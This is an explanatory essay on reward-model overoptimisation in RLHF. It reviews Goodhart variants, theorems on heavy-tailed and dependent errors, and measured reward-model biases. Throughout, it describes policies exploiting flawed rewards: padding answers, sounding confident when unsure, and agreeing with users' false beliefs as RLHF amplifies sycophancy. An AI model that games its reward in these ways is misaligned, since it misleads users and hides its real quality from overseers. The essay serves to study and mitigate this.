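Wen and colleagues trained ten reward models from the same 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model, flipping a different share of the training labels for each. Each model served as the gold standard with the other nine as proxies, which gave 90 pairs. They ran best-of-n with n up to 1,280, a KL divergence of about 6 nats.

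The pairs followed a general trend, but some lay well away from the predicted curve, which should not happen if normal noise were the only source of error. Proxies with similar accuracy could also lead to quite different results. The choice of gold model mattered a great deal too. When the gold model had been trained on unflipped labels, its score hardly fell as optimisation increased, but when 15% of its training labels had been flipped, its score declined noticeably for nearly every proxy. Wen and colleagues conclude that regressional Goodhart dominated in the first case and that more complex effects were involved in the second.

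The first case is the best experimental support for the view that noise merely weakens optimisation, since it shows almost no decline under substantial optimisation against imperfect reward models. But the setting is favourable, because all ten models started from the same language model and learned from largely the same comparisons, so they probably share many mistakes. This design counts any mistake that the gold model shares with a proxy as true reward, so human judges may notice a decline that does not appear in the flat curves.

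## The view that noise alone can cancel the gains

The argument that noise only makes optimisation less efficient assumes that errors are normally distributed, which makes very large errors extremely rare. Drake Thomas and Thomas Kwa (2023), in *When is Goodhart catastrophic?*, pointed out that other kinds of noise can undo all the gains from optimisation. As the proxy reward U goes up, the true reward V rises at first and then falls back towards its average for unselected answers. This can happen even if the error ε is independent of V, so it does not require a systematic flaw in the reward model.

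### One huge error or two moderate contributions

An answer could reach a proxy reward of 8 with V = 4 and ε = 4, or with V = 0 and ε = 8. If V and ε are independent standard normal variables, the probability density of each combination is proportional to exp(−(V² + ε²)/2). This gives e^(−16) for the first combination and e^(−32) for the second, so the first is about nine million times as likely. Normal variables take extreme values so rarely that a very high score nearly always combines a fairly large V with a fairly large ε.

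Now suppose that V and ε each have a density proportional to exp(−√|x|), which falls much more slowly, and consider a proxy reward of 100. An even split of 50 and 50 has a relative density of e^(−14.1), while a split of 100 and 0 has e^(−10), making it about 63 times as likely. Answers with extreme scores are therefore either exceptionally good or exceptionally overrated, and seldom moderately good and moderately overrated.

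A distribution is light-tailed if its extreme values become rare at least exponentially fast, and heavy-tailed if they become rare more slowly than any exponential. For densities that fall like exp(−|x|^c), according to Thomas and Kwa, high scores reflect a mix of V and ε when c > 1, but come almost entirely from one or the other when c < 1.

Heavy-tailed noise doesn't cancel the gains by itself. In the example with exp(−√|x|), V and ε have the same distribution, so by symmetry half of an extreme score is still true reward on average. The gains disappear if ε has a sufficiently heavier tail than V, because then nearly all answers with extreme scores are overrated. If V has the heavier tail, hard selection finds exceptionally good answers instead. In the earlier example of a reward model that confuses clarity with a habit of wording, the outcome would depend on whether extreme cases of the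 habit are more common than extreme clarity.

### The two theorems

Thomas and Kwa model optimisation as drawing at random from all the answers whose proxy reward U is at least t. Best-of-n does roughly the same thing, since its winner typically comes from about the top 1/n of scores. They then study how the average true reward V of these answers, E[V | U ≥ t], changes as t grows.

Kwa and colleagues prove that it returns to E[V], the average for unselected answers, if V and ε are independent and three conditions hold:

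- V has a finite average.
- ε is subexponential, which is slightly stronger than heavy-tailed. It means that when the sum of two independent errors is very large, one of them nearly always accounts for almost all of it.
- V has a lighter tail than ε by more than a linear factor, so that t^p · P(V > t) / P(ε > t) tends to zero for some p > 1.

Log-normal distributions and power laws are both subexponential. Kwa and colleagues call this outcome catastrophic Goodhart. They also prove a contrasting theorem for lighter noise. If V and ε are independent, V has a finite average but no upper limit, and P(ε > t + 1) / P(ε > t) tends to zero, then E[V | U ≥ t] grows without limit. Normal noise satisfies this condition, and so does any noise with a maximum size. (They prove related results for reinforcement learning with a KL penalty.)

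Comparing an answer with V = 1 to one with V = 0 shows the reason for the difference. To reach a proxy reward of 10, the better answer needs an error of at least 9 and the other needs at least 10. With standard normal noise, errors above 9 are about 15,000 times as common as errors above 10, so selection strongly favours the better answer. If the chance of an error above x instead falls in proportion to 1/x³, errors above 9 are only 1.37 times as common as errors above 10. With this second kind of noise, the better answer is only 3% more likely than the other to reach a proxy reward of 100.

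With heavy-tailed noise, then, the answers that pass a high enough threshold have nearly the same mix of true rewards as those that don't. The rest of the proof deals with two ways this could fail. Some answers might pass because V is enormous, but the third condition makes these much rarer than answers with enormous errors. Others might combine a moderately large V with a moderately large ε, but subexponential noise makes these too rare to matter.

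The proof for lighter noise takes any quality level c and compares answers with V below c to answers with V above c + 1. The second group can pass the threshold t with errors at least one point smaller. As t grows, these smaller errors become overwhelmingly more common than the larger ones, so almost all the selected answers have V above c. Since this holds for every c, the average V of the selected answers grows without bound.

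The condition in this second theorem is stricter than light-tailedness. Laplace noise is light-tailed, since its density falls exponentially on both sides of zero. But with a scale of 1, errors above t + 1 are 1/e times as common as errors above t for any positive t, so the ratio doesn't tend to zero. If V is standard normal, its average levels off at 1 as the score rises, so Laplace noise stops the gains from growing but doesn't cancel them.

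Neither theorem specifies how much optimisation it takes to get near the limit. Kwa and colleagues explored this by simulating best-of-n with n up to 65,536. They gave V a standard deviation of 2 and most of their error distributions a standard deviation of 1, so four-fifths of the variance in scores came from real differences in quality. If both were normal, such a reward model would pick the better of two answers 85% of the time, which is very good. With normal errors, V rose over the whole range of n. They also tried log-normal errors and errors from the Student-t distribution, which looks like a bell curve but has heavy tails. In five of six combinations, V started to fall at an n of roughly 100 or 1,000, and in the sixth it started to fall only near the top of the range. With errors from the Lévy distribution, which has infinite variance, selection never noticeably raised V.

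The theorems are also idealised because the errors of a language model with a limited answer length cannot strictly be heavy-tailed. Such a model can give only finitely many answers, so its errors have a maximum. Kwa and colleagues count errors as effectively heavy-tailed if the errors get large enough and a heavy-tailed distribution describes them well over their range.

### Three kinds of noise when half the answers are correct

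True reward often has a maximum as well, since a maths answer can't be better than correct. Gui, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *Whether or Where?*, work out what independent noise does in this case. Let V be 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, and suppose that half of the starting policy's answers are correct. A correct answer with proxy reward s must have an error of s − 1, and a wrong one must have an error of s. If p is the density of the error, the odds that an answer with this score is correct are therefore

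p(s − 1) / p(s).

The density of Laplace noise with scale 1 falls by a factor of e for every extra point of error. At any score of 1 or more, the odds that an answer is correct are therefore e to 1, a probability of 73%. The table gives the same calculation for standard normal noise and for Student-t noise with three degrees of freedom.

| Proxy reward | Correct, normal noise | Correct, Laplace noise | Correct, Student-t noise |
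|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 62% | 73% | 64% |
| 2 | 82% | 73% | 75% |
| 5 | 99% | 73% | 68% |
| 10 | 99.99% | 73% | 60% |
| 100 | over 99.99% | 73% | 51% |
| Limit | 100% | 73% | 50% |

Gui and colleagues show that the limiting accuracy depends only on how steeply the logarithm of the noise density eventually falls. If it falls by λ per point, the limiting accuracy is 1/(1 + e^(−λ)). For normal noise, the slope keeps getting steeper, so a sufficiently extreme score almost certainly comes from a correct answer. For Laplace noise, the slope is constant, and halving the scale to 0.5 would raise the limit to 88%. For Student-t noise, the slope flattens to zero, so an extreme score carries no information about whether the answer is correct.

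Best-of-n approaches these limits gradually. With the Student-t noise in the table, Gui and colleagues find that n = 11 is best, with an accuracy of about 73%. Their formulas imply that accuracy then falls to about 66% at n = 100, 58% at n = 1,000 and 52% at n = 100,000. The noise eventually cancels the gains, but best-of-1,000 is still clearly better than a single draw.

The best n depends mainly on how heavy the tail is. It is 5 with one degree of freedom and between 22 and 24 with five degrees of freedom, and tripling the size of the noise hardly changes these values. Larger noise mostly reduces the gain at the best n.

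In simulations with V spread evenly over a fixed range, Gui and colleagues increased n to 512 at six levels of correlation between V and U. When the noise followed a Student-t distribution with 2.5, 3, 4 or 6 degrees of freedom, the true reward peaked and then fell at every correlation level, even 0.95. With 30 degrees of freedom, it was still rising at n = 512. The theory implies that it must eventually return to its starting average, so a reward that rises throughout a test could still fall later.

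A small share of heavy-tailed errors has the same delayed effect. Suppose that a reward model's errors are normally distributed except for one answer in a million, whose error comes from a power law. By Gui and colleagues' bound, this changes the accuracy of best-of-1,000 by at most 0.1 percentage points. Under extreme enough selection, however, the rare errors remove the whole gain, because nearly all the highest-scoring answers then have them. This delay makes the view hard to refute by experiment, but heavy tails may also have no practical effect at the amounts of optimisation that developers use.

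### Is "no better than the start" catastrophic?

If the error is independent of V, answers selected for a high score can't be worse on average than unselected ones. *Catastrophic Regressional Goodhart*, Thomas and Kwa's follow-up post, has a short proof. Among answers with one particular error, say ε = 3, keeping those with U ≥ t means keeping those with V ≥ t − 3, which can't lower their average V. The same is true for every other value of ε. Because V and ε are independent, all these groups start with the same average V, so the combined average can't fall below it. The argument also applies to best-of-n.

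One reader of the original post objected to the word "catastrophic", arguing that ending up where you started isn't very bad. An AI company might even find the result reassuring, the reader said, since the worst outcome would be wasted effort. The authors replied that they had meant to echo "catastrophic forgetting", in which a neural network loses one skill while learning another but doesn't become much worse at it than chance. They also questioned whether the starting point is harmless. If alignment training leaves a model no better aligned than before, it has failed, and with a vastly more capable model that failure could be a disaster.

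The objection seems right for systems like InstructGPT, whose starting policy already gave usable answers. These systems would lose only the improvement from training, and a developer who stopped training near the peak would keep most of that improvement. The reply is stronger when the reward model is supposed to supply safety that the starting policy lacks.

The proof also suggests a test. If heavy optimisation pushes the true reward below its starting level, independent noise can't be the whole explanation.

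### When wrong answers have more variable scores

This protection disappears if the size of the error depends on quality, even when errors average zero at every level of quality. *Catastrophic Regressional Goodhart* describes an extreme case in which worse answers have larger errors and a fair coin decides whether each error is positive or negative. The highest scores then go to terrible answers with positive errors. As the threshold rises, the average true reward falls without limit.

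Errors that depend on quality don't count as noise here, and they can do harm without being heavy-tailed. Gui and colleagues consider errors that are normally distributed at every level of quality, with a standard deviation σ that varies between levels. They prove that extreme selection ends up choosing answers from whichever level has the largest σ. At an extreme score s, the log-density of the error needed to reach it is roughly −s²/(2σ²), so a difference in σ changes the log-density in proportion to s². A difference in true reward changes it only in proportion to s, so the effect of σ dominates as s grows.

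They also simulated this, with errors about seven times as large for the worst answers as for the best. In four of six settings, the true reward of best-of-n peaked and then fell. In the worst setting, it dropped by 1.94 standard deviations of V and ended below the average for a random answer. Yet in one of those four settings, the proxy still ranked pairs of answers correctly 83% of the time.

Yano, Ishibashi and Oyamada (2026), in *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems*, estimate when such a decline sets in. They treat best-of-n as a contest between the highest-scoring correct answer and the highest-scoring wrong one. Suppose that the scores of correct answers are normal with mean μc and standard deviation σc, and those of wrong answers are normal with mean μw and standard deviation σw. The highest of n normal draws is roughly the mean plus √(2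 log n) standard deviations. Setting the two maxima equal gives

μc + σc·√(2 log n) = μw + σw·√(2 log n),

and solving for n gives the crossover

n* = exp( (μc − μw)² / (2(σw − σc)²) ).

The formula matters when correct answers score higher on average but wrong answers have more variable scores. Accuracy improves with few draws because of the higher average, but eventually tends to zero with many draws because the larger spread produces more of the top scores. The crossover is very sensitive to the difference in spread. If the means differ by 1 and σc = 1, n* is about 3,000 for σw = 1.25 but about 7 for σw = 1.5.

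Yano and colleagues describe n* as a rough scale rather than the exact best choice of n. The approximation for the highest of n draws is poor when n is small, and the formula ignores what share of the answers is correct. The table compares n* with best-of-n accuracy calculated directly from the two normal distributions, assuming half of the answers are correct.

| | σw = 1.25 | σw = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|
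| Correct answer scores higher in a mixed pair | 73% | 71% |
| n* from the formula | about 3,000 | about 7 |
| Best n | about 30 | about 5 |
| Accuracy at the best n | 74% | 65% |
| Accuracy at n = 100 | 73% | 45% |
| Accuracy at n = 1,000 | 67% | 21% |

For σw = 1.5 the formula comes close to the best n, but for σw = 1.25 it is about a hundred times too high. With σw = 1.25, accuracy has already fallen to about 63% at n = 3,000, though it doesn't drop below the 50% of a single draw until n reaches the tens of thousands. The formula correctly shows that a modest change in spread makes an enormous difference, but it isn't accurate enough for choosing n.

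The first row is more worrying for evaluation, because two reward models that look almost equally good at comparing a correct answer with a wrong one can behave very differently at n = 1,000. Yano and colleagues found that real reward models gave correct answers to maths and coding problems higher scores on average, but that the scores of wrong answers often had a larger spread.

### A case where smaller errors do more harm

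It is not enough for the errors to be unbiased and light-tailed at every level of quality. Kwa and colleagues give a counterexample in which V is standard normal. The error ε is normal with mean zero and variance 4 when V lies between −1 and 1, and exactly zero otherwise, so the reward model scores the best and worst answers perfectly.

If the errors had variance 4 for all answers, independently of V, the normal model would apply with k = 1/5. The average true reward would be 20 at a proxy reward of 100, and it would keep growing as the proxy reward rose. In the counterexample, the average never exceeds 1 at high scores. An excellent answer needs a true reward of 10 to reach a score of 10, because its score contains no error. A mediocre answer can reach the same score with an error of 9 or 10, about five standard deviations, which is far more likely, so most answers with high scores are mediocre.

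Kwa and colleagues give the limit of the average true reward as 0, but this appears to be a mistake. Among answers with V between −1 and 1, the density of V at a given proxy reward u is proportional to

exp(−V²/2) · exp(−(u − V)²/8).

Expanding the second square and dropping the factor that doesn't depend on V leaves

exp(−5V²/8 + uV/4).

The term uV/4 increasingly favours higher values of V as u grows, so the distribution concentrates at the top of the range and its average approaches 1. The average is about 0.56 at u = 10, 0.76 at u = 20 and 0.96 at u = 100. This also fits Gui and colleagues' analysis, in which an extreme score selects first for the answers with the largest errors and then, among those, for the highest true reward.

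The correction makes the outcome somewhat better, since selection still gains one standard deviation of quality. But V stays bounded with or without it, so unbiased, light-tailed errors are not enough for unlimited gains. The unlimited gains under independent normal noise require the reward model to overrate excellent answers as often, and by as much, as mediocre ones.

Thomas and Kwa themselves call independence a strong assumption. They expect more complicated plans to have larger effects on the world, and so to vary more in value, and also to be harder to evaluate. Kwa and colleagues think the most likely cause of the falling gold scores that Gao and colleagues observed is that error and true reward are not independent, since the open reward models they examined appeared to be light-tailed.

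## The view that systematic error, not noise, does the damage

Thomas and Kwa's critics mostly accept the theorems but doubt that they describe real reward models. They argue that a reward model's mistakes depend on the kind of answer it is scoring. For example, it may overrate answers that are long, confident or unlike any in its training data. Optimisation then moves the policy towards those answers, and the true reward V can fall below its starting level, which independent noise cannot cause.

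### The objection to independence

Leo Gao, who led the 2022 overoptimisation experiment, commented on Thomas and Kwa's original post that dependent errors seemed a much more likely cause of catastrophic Goodhart than independent, heavy-tailed ones. Another reader argued that people worry about Goodhart's law because a proxy that works well in the ordinary cases it was chosen for may be unrelated to the goal, or even opposed to it, in other domains. For example, a smiling face usually means a happy person, but it wouldn't in a world with far more artificial faces than people. Similarly, an expert's opinion of a research proposal is usually informative unless the proposal is an extremely skilled piece of psychological manipulation.

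A critic in a separate discussion objected to the equation U = V + ε because it suggests that every score contains the true reward with something added. The difference between any two functions U and V can be called an "error", even if they are unrelated. Whatever maximises U will then tend to have a large error, while V may have nothing to do with the result. Kwa replied that when a reward model is trained to approximate V, the two agree because of features in the data, not by coincidence. Some features of a proposal, such as a working solution, raise both its rating and its quality, while others, such as sophisticated words and an optimistic tone, raise only the rating. Thomas and Kwa argue that assuming the two groups are independent is reasonable in a toy model.

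In their reply, they largely agreed with their critics that extremal Goodhart is more important overall. They had assumed independence because they set out to model regressional Goodhart, and they pointed out that other researchers had already formalised the extremal case.

### What dependence changes in the mathematics

Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, drop the independence assumption in two cases. In the first, V and ε are jointly normal with covariance c. The average true reward at a proxy reward of u is then

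E[V | U = u] = u · (Var(V) + c) / (Var(V) + Var(ε) + 2c).

With c = 0, this is the formula for independent normal noise. If V varies more than ε, the fraction is positive whatever the covariance, so the average true reward still rises with the proxy. If ε varies more, the fraction can be negative. For example, with Var(V) = 1, Var(ε) = 4 and c = −1.5, each extra point of proxy reward lowers the average true reward by a quarter point.

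In either case the relation is a straight line, so the true reward either rises or falls throughout. Gao and colleagues observed a rise followed by a fall, which a correlation between error and quality is not enough to explain. Either the relation between the two changes as optimisation proceeds, or the distributions are not normal.

The second case is much worse. True reward, V, follows an exponential distribution with an average of 1 and a minimum of 0, and answers with lower V tend to have larger errors. In the simplest version, an error exceeds x with probability 1/x. Among answers with a proxy reward above 100, the average true reward is then about 0.01. Independent noise with the same heavy tail would have left the average unchanged at 1.

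Majka and El-Mhamdi also find that a lighter tail makes the fall faster. If errors exceed x with probability 1/x², the average at the same threshold is about 0.0001. This contradicts the usual advice that lighter tails are safer, but it comes from one specially constructed form of dependence that nobody has shown in learned rewards.

### Height, basketball and answer length

Garrabrant's original examples of the variants of Goodhart's law are about height and basketball. In the regressional example, height helps in basketball, so tall people tend to play better, but the best player may be only 6 feet 3 inches tall, and a random seven-footer would probably not play as well. The extremal example is Robert Wadlow, the tallest person on record at 8 feet 11 inches. He had a growth disorder and needed leg braces to walk, and at his height the ordinary relation between height and skill no longer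 held. The causal example swaps the goal and the proxy. Someone who wants to be taller notices that good basketball players are tall, and takes up basketball.

The length of an answer can mislead a reward model in each of these ways.

If length is a noisy sign of quality, longer answers are better on average, but with a lot of scatter. The longest answers are then better than average but not the best. The effect of strong optimisation on the true reward depends on how the scatter is distributed, as in the theorems on independent noise.

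To illustrate extremal Goodhart, suppose an answer gains one point of true reward for each hundred words up to 400, then loses half a point for each further hundred. If all the training answers are shorter than 400 words, they contain no evidence of this decline, and the reward model may learn to add a point per hundred words indefinitely. The proxy and true rewards are both 4 at 400 words, but at 1,000 words the proxy reward is 10 and the true reward is 1. Beyond 1,200 words the true reward is negative. Gao and colleagues also use length as their example, and mention that optimised policies in other experiments with the InstructGPT setup wrote very long answers where short ones would have been better.

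In the causal case, length is a by-product of information. Suppose V is the number of useful facts in an answer, each fact takes about 30 words, and the reward model gives one point per 30 words. An answer with ten facts in 300 words scores 10. If the policy spreads the same ten facts over 600 words, the score doubles to 20, but the true reward stays at 10, or drops if readers dislike padding.

| | Regressional | Extremal | Causal |
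|---|---|---|---|
| True reward under strong optimisation | Keeps rising if the noise is normal; returns to its starting average if the noise has a much heavier tail than V | Rises at first, then can fall without limit | Stops rising once the policy raises the feature directly; falls if the feature has a cost |
| Effect of more training data of the same kind | Reduces errors that come from having too few comparisons | Little, because the new answers cover the same range | Little, because the new answers contain the same correlation |
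| Identifying test | Retrain with another random seed and see which scores change | Have people judge answers from outside the training range | Change only the feature and see whether quality changes with the score |

Retraining detects only some of the noise. In the earlier example, half of the reward model's clarity feature was wording. Retraining with a new seed would not help if the features stayed the same, because every retrained model would overrate "Put simply". Several reward models can also extrapolate the same wrong line beyond 400 words. If models trained with different seeds disagree, at least one of their scores is wrong, but their agreement is only weak evidence that a score is right.

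Causal and regressional Goodhart overlap. In the padding example, U equals the number of facts plus the number of padding words divided by 30, so the padding is the error. If the starting policy pads good and bad answers equally, the error is independent of V and the example fits the regressional model exactly. For this reason, Gao and colleagues call causal Goodhart a generalisation of regressional Goodhart. Noise is correlated with the proxy reward because it is part of it, but increasing the noise does not increase the true reward. Causal Goodhart covers any feature with that property, including features strongly correlated with quality in ordinary answers.

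The effect of rewarding length depends on the optimisation method. Best-of-n only selects among answers sampled from the starting policy. If that policy seldom pads its answers, the longest ones usually contain more facts, so choosing them improves quality. Reinforcement learning can teach the policy to pad, which breaks the correlation between length and quality.

*Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026), a survey of how models exploit flawed rewards, combines the extremal and causal explanations. Strong optimisation moves the policy into regions with few training examples, where superficial signs of quality dominate the score. Those signs are also easier to produce than better reasoning. Wang and colleagues trace both problems to compression. The reward model reduces the many things people want from an answer to one number, so very different answers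 can receive the same score. Their account is a hypothesis that organises many earlier findings, so it is not independent evidence that systematic errors outweigh noise.

### When the proxy leaves something out

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2020), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, give a mathematical version of the worry about lost information. Their main assumptions are that the true reward increases with every one of several features, that limited resources mean more of one feature eventually requires less of another, and that the proxy counts only some of the features. An optimiser then takes resources from the omitted features until these reach their minimum. Under further conditions, the true reward falls without limit.

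For an invented example, take a 300-word answer with a words of instructions and b words of warnings, where

V = log a + log b and U = log a.

Because of the logarithms, the first few words of each kind matter most. The starting policy writes 50 words of instructions and 250 words of warnings.

| Instructions / warnings | Change in proxy reward | Change in true reward |
|---|---|---|
| 50 / 250 | 0 | 0 |
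| 150 / 150 | +1.10 | +0.59 |
| 250 / 50 | +1.61 | 0 |
| 290 / 10 | +1.76 | −1.46 |
| 299 / 1 | +1.79 | −3.73 |

At first the optimiser improves the answer by shifting words from overlong warnings to instructions. Later it removes warnings that the reader needs, and most of the damage comes with the last small gains in proxy reward. The error is −log b, which hardly varies among answers with similar amounts of warning, so the proxy would look almost perfect in a test on such answers. Gao and colleagues compare this kind of omission to extremal Goodhart, and note that Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's toy environments produce curves very similar to their own.

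One reader of Thomas and Kwa's post found the result unsurprising and perhaps misleading, because its assumption about resources rules out improvements that use no resources. For example, someone who has been sleeping on the floor for no reason can move to a bed and be better off in every respect. Another reader answered that every improvement uses some resources, and instead doubted that true reward always increases with each feature.

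The objection about free improvements has some force for language models. Rewriting a clumsy sentence can make it both clearer and shorter, which leaves more room for warnings. Optimising an incomplete proxy may therefore improve even the omitted features for a while. The objection is weaker for extreme optimisation, because free improvements eventually run out and further gains on the proxy then reduce the omitted features. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also show that the outcome can be much better if people update the proxy during optimisation, so that it includes an omitted feature before that feature is depleted.

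### Reward models that respond to length, hedging and agreement

Real reward models make systematic errors. *One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) tested five reward models, including the leader on a major reward-model benchmark. To test for length bias, the researchers used school-level maths problems and prepared three answers to each: a correct one averaging 171 words, a wrong one averaging 184, and a wordier version of the correct one averaging 477. A reward model that judged only correctness would prefer each correct answer to the wrong one equally often.

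None of the five did. The oldest could not tell right from wrong when the answers were of similar length, but it usually picked the correct answer when that was longer. Several newer models had the opposite bias and sometimes preferred a short wrong answer to a long correct one. Their developers had curated the training data to remove the preference for length, and Fein and colleagues conclude that such efforts can overcorrect. *Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF* (2026) also found that standard reward models scored longer maths answers markedly lower.

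These opposite results suggest that the direction of the bias comes from the training data. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) cites evidence that annotators' preferred answers are disproportionately long, so a reward model can learn to treat length as a sign of quality. The same paper reports a similar problem in training that grades answers against written criteria. In one such setup, 90.2% of the weight was on criteria about whether something is present in the answer, and longer answers to the same prompt tended to meet more of them.

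Hedging has a more consistent effect. When Fein and colleagues put "I'm not entirely sure, but I think the answer is" in front of correct answers, the reward models' accuracy fell by an average of 22.6%. All five models also scored a wrong answer higher when it was stated directly than when it was hedged. A policy trained against such a reward model can get a higher reward by sounding sure, whether or not its answer is right. *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* (2026) covers smaller habits of style, including paragraph breaks, bold type and exclamation marks, as in "Sure!".

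Another bias is towards sycophancy, which here means agreeing with users when they are wrong. Fein and colleagues report that it persists in current reward models, and two other experiments measured how much a phrase of agreement can mislead them. *Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF* added a sycophantic opening to test answers with 30% probability, whether they were preferred or rejected. A standard reward model's accuracy fell by 11.4 percentage points on familiar kinds of data and by 5.8 points on unfamiliar ones.

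*Debiasing Reward Models by Representation Learning with Guarantees* (2025) went further and deliberately built a bias into its training data, where "Yes, you are right" tended to accompany correct answers. The test data weakened that link to varying degrees. In the worst case, an ordinary reward model was right 47% of the time, compared with 49% for a random one. The result shows how badly a reward model can fail when a cue stops working, but because the correlation was artificial, it does not show how strong such cues are in ordinary preference data.

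Explicit instructions to the judges may not prevent the problem. In *From Constitutions to Control* (2026), a Gemma language model compared answers using Anthropic's constitution for Claude, which discourages sycophancy. The researchers then fitted a reward model to its judgements, scoring answers as a weighted sum of named qualities. The weight on sycophancy was positive, so the judgements had favoured sycophancy despite the constitution.

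In most of these experiments, researchers edit an answer and measure how the score changes, which is the test for causal Goodhart. The results show clearly that the error depends on features of the answer. But nobody optimised a policy in these tests, so they don't show how much damage the biases do compared with noise.

### How a small bias grows

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, work out what optimisation does to a bias of this kind. Let A be 1 for an answer that agrees with a user's false belief and 0 for one that corrects it. Under the ideal policy for reinforcement learning with a KL penalty, the share of agreeing answers changes by

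Cov(A, exp(U/β)) / E[exp(U/β)],

with both quantities calculated over the starting policy's answers. Sycophancy therefore grows exactly when agreeing answers have a higher average value of exp(U/β) than corrective ones. When optimisation is weak, it is enough to compare their average proxy rewards.

Suppose that 20% of the starting policy's answers agree with the user and the rest correct the user. Each corrective answer has a true reward of 1 and no error, while each agreeing answer has a true reward of 0 and an error of 1.5. The proxy reward is therefore 1 for corrective answers and 1.5 for agreeing ones. At β = 0.5, the share of agreeing answers doubles to 40% and the average true reward falls from 0.8 to 0.6. At β = 0.1, their share is 97% and the average true reward is 0.03. The true reward collapses because every agreeing answer has the same positive error. No error exceeds 1.5, so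 the collapse does not require a heavy tail.

In experiments with several models, datasets and ways of introducing bias, Shapira and colleagues found that reward gaps favouring agreement were common and predicted whether sycophancy would rise or fall. This is more direct evidence for the systematic view than tests on edited answers, because it connects a measured bias to a change in behaviour under optimisation. However, the experiments cover only sycophancy and don't measure how much of the total loss of true reward comes from bias and how much from noise.

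The theory also implies that the effect nearly vanishes if the starting policy almost never agrees with false beliefs, unless optimisation is strong. If only one answer in a thousand agrees, the same half-point lead raises the share that agree to 0.3% at β = 0.5, but to 13% at β = 0.1.

Light optimisation can even reduce sycophancy before stronger optimisation increases it. Shapira and colleagues point out that a few agreeing answers with very high scores can eventually outweigh the lower average score of agreeing answers. Suppose corrective answers always score 1, while 99% of agreeing answers score 0 and the other 1% score 3. The share of agreeing answers starts at 20%, falls to about 15% at β = 0.5, and rises to 66% under the stronger optimisation of β = 0.3. A developer who tested only β = 0.5 would conclude that the reward model discourages sycophancy.

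## What measurements of reward-model error show

Worked examples like these assume a particular pattern of errors. Whether real reward models behave the same way depends on how heavy-tailed their errors are and whether those errors vary with the true quality of the answer. Both are hard to measure because researchers usually can't observe the true reward. They therefore began by measuring the scores alone. Later, they compared scores with true reward directly, using synthetic gold models or problems with checkable answers.

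### The tails of the scores

Kwa and colleagues examined two open reward models, a small one built on Pythia 1.4B and the larger Starling 7B-alpha. They used both models to score 30,000 sequences of random tokens (word fragments). Because random text does not resemble a policy's answers, they also had Llama 7B-chat write 16,000 short sequences and scored these with Starling.

Starling's scores for the Llama-written text were roughly normal, with the longer tail on the low side. The Pythia model's scores for random text also looked normal. Starling's scores for random text were harder to interpret because they had a heavier tail than a normal distribution, and one outlier could have indicated a heavy tail in the technical sense. Kwa and colleagues give more weight to the Llama-written text because Llama is a more realistic starting policy.

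Random sampling seldom turns up extreme scores, so the researchers also ran an automated search for sequences that Starling scores highly. With a heavy enough tail, a policy could raise its average score a great deal by occasionally giving an extreme answer, while adding little KL divergence. The search found no sequence that would allow this. Its best sequence was so improbable under Llama that using it 1% of the time would add about 13 nats of KL divergence and raise the average score by less than 0.03 points. If scores are normal, simply selecting high-scoring answers raises the average by nearly five standard deviations at the same KL divergence. But the search covered only a tiny part of the possible sequences, so it can't rule out better ones.

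Kwa and colleagues take the light-tailed scores as a sign that the errors are light-tailed too. Light-tailed errors that are independent of true reward should not cause the overoptimisation that Gao and colleagues observed, so Kwa and colleagues attribute it to dependence between error and true reward.

The tails of the scores are only indirect evidence about the tails of the errors. V and ε could both be heavy-tailed while their sum U is light-tailed, if huge positive errors nearly always occurred on terrible answers. Kwa and colleagues consider this unlikely. It would also make the errors dependent on V, so it wouldn't support the idea that independent noise explains the falling gold scores. If the errors were independent of V and had a heavy upper tail, the scores would have one too.

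A more serious weakness is that the light tails were found in open reward models, while the falling gold scores came from OpenAI's. Kwa and colleagues acknowledge that OpenAI's models may have had heavy-tailed errors even if the open ones do not, or that a better search might find heavy tails in the open ones. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards*, also report that widely used open reward models often look light-tailed on familiar kinds of prompts. They had to create heavy tails artificially to study them.

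One method applied a power transformation that changed the tail of the scores but not the order of the answers. Best-of-n picks the same answer before and after such a transformation. For instance, replacing normally distributed scores with their exponentials produces a heavy-tailed log-normal distribution but doesn't change which answer wins. The tail of the scores therefore isn't enough to determine whether best-of-n will fail. Reinforcement learning, however, depends on the size of the scores as well as their order.

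### A different meaning of "heavy tail"

Hsu, Lei and Chen (2026), in *Best-of-Tails*, estimated tails separately for 500 prompts, with 1,024 answers to each, and found that they ranged widely from light to heavy. This seems to conflict with the roughly normal scores above, but the term means something else here. Hsu and colleagues rescale scores to lie between 0 and 1 and look at the gap between an answer's score and the maximum. They assume that

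P(gap ≤ g) ≈ g^(1/κ),

and call the tail heavy when κ is large. At κ = 0.1, only one answer in ten billion scores within 0.1 of the maximum. At κ = 1, one in ten does, and at κ = 10, 79% do. A heavy tail in this sense means that scores crowd together near the top of the scale. In the sense used by Kwa and colleagues, scores that can't exceed 1 have no heavy upper tail at all.

The estimates show that score distributions differ a lot between prompts, which a single histogram of pooled scores would hide. Each estimate uses the 32 highest of the 1,024 scores, giving a standard error of about 18% if the formula holds. Hsu and colleagues warn that their estimator is noisy with fewer than about 50 answers and that several separate clusters of scores can make it inaccurate. They also calculate κ from the proxy reward alone, so κ doesn't measure whether the high-scoring answers are good.

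### What accuracy leaves out

The simplest way to compare scores with true reward is to measure accuracy on pairs of answers. If the noise is independent and normal, accuracy determines k, and therefore √k, the share of the possible gain that best-of-n achieves. That share would be 45% at 65% accuracy, 71% at 75% and 89% at 85%. Two reward models with the same accuracy would then be equally useful.

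Wen and colleagues measured this share for their 90 pairs of gold and proxy models. They divided the rise in gold score from optimising the proxy by the rise from optimising the gold model with the same settings. More accurate proxies generally did better, with a rank correlation of 0.75 for best-of-n and 0.61 for PPO. A correlation of 1 would mean that the more accurate proxy always did better. The lower correlations are consistent with the differences they found between proxies of similar accuracy.

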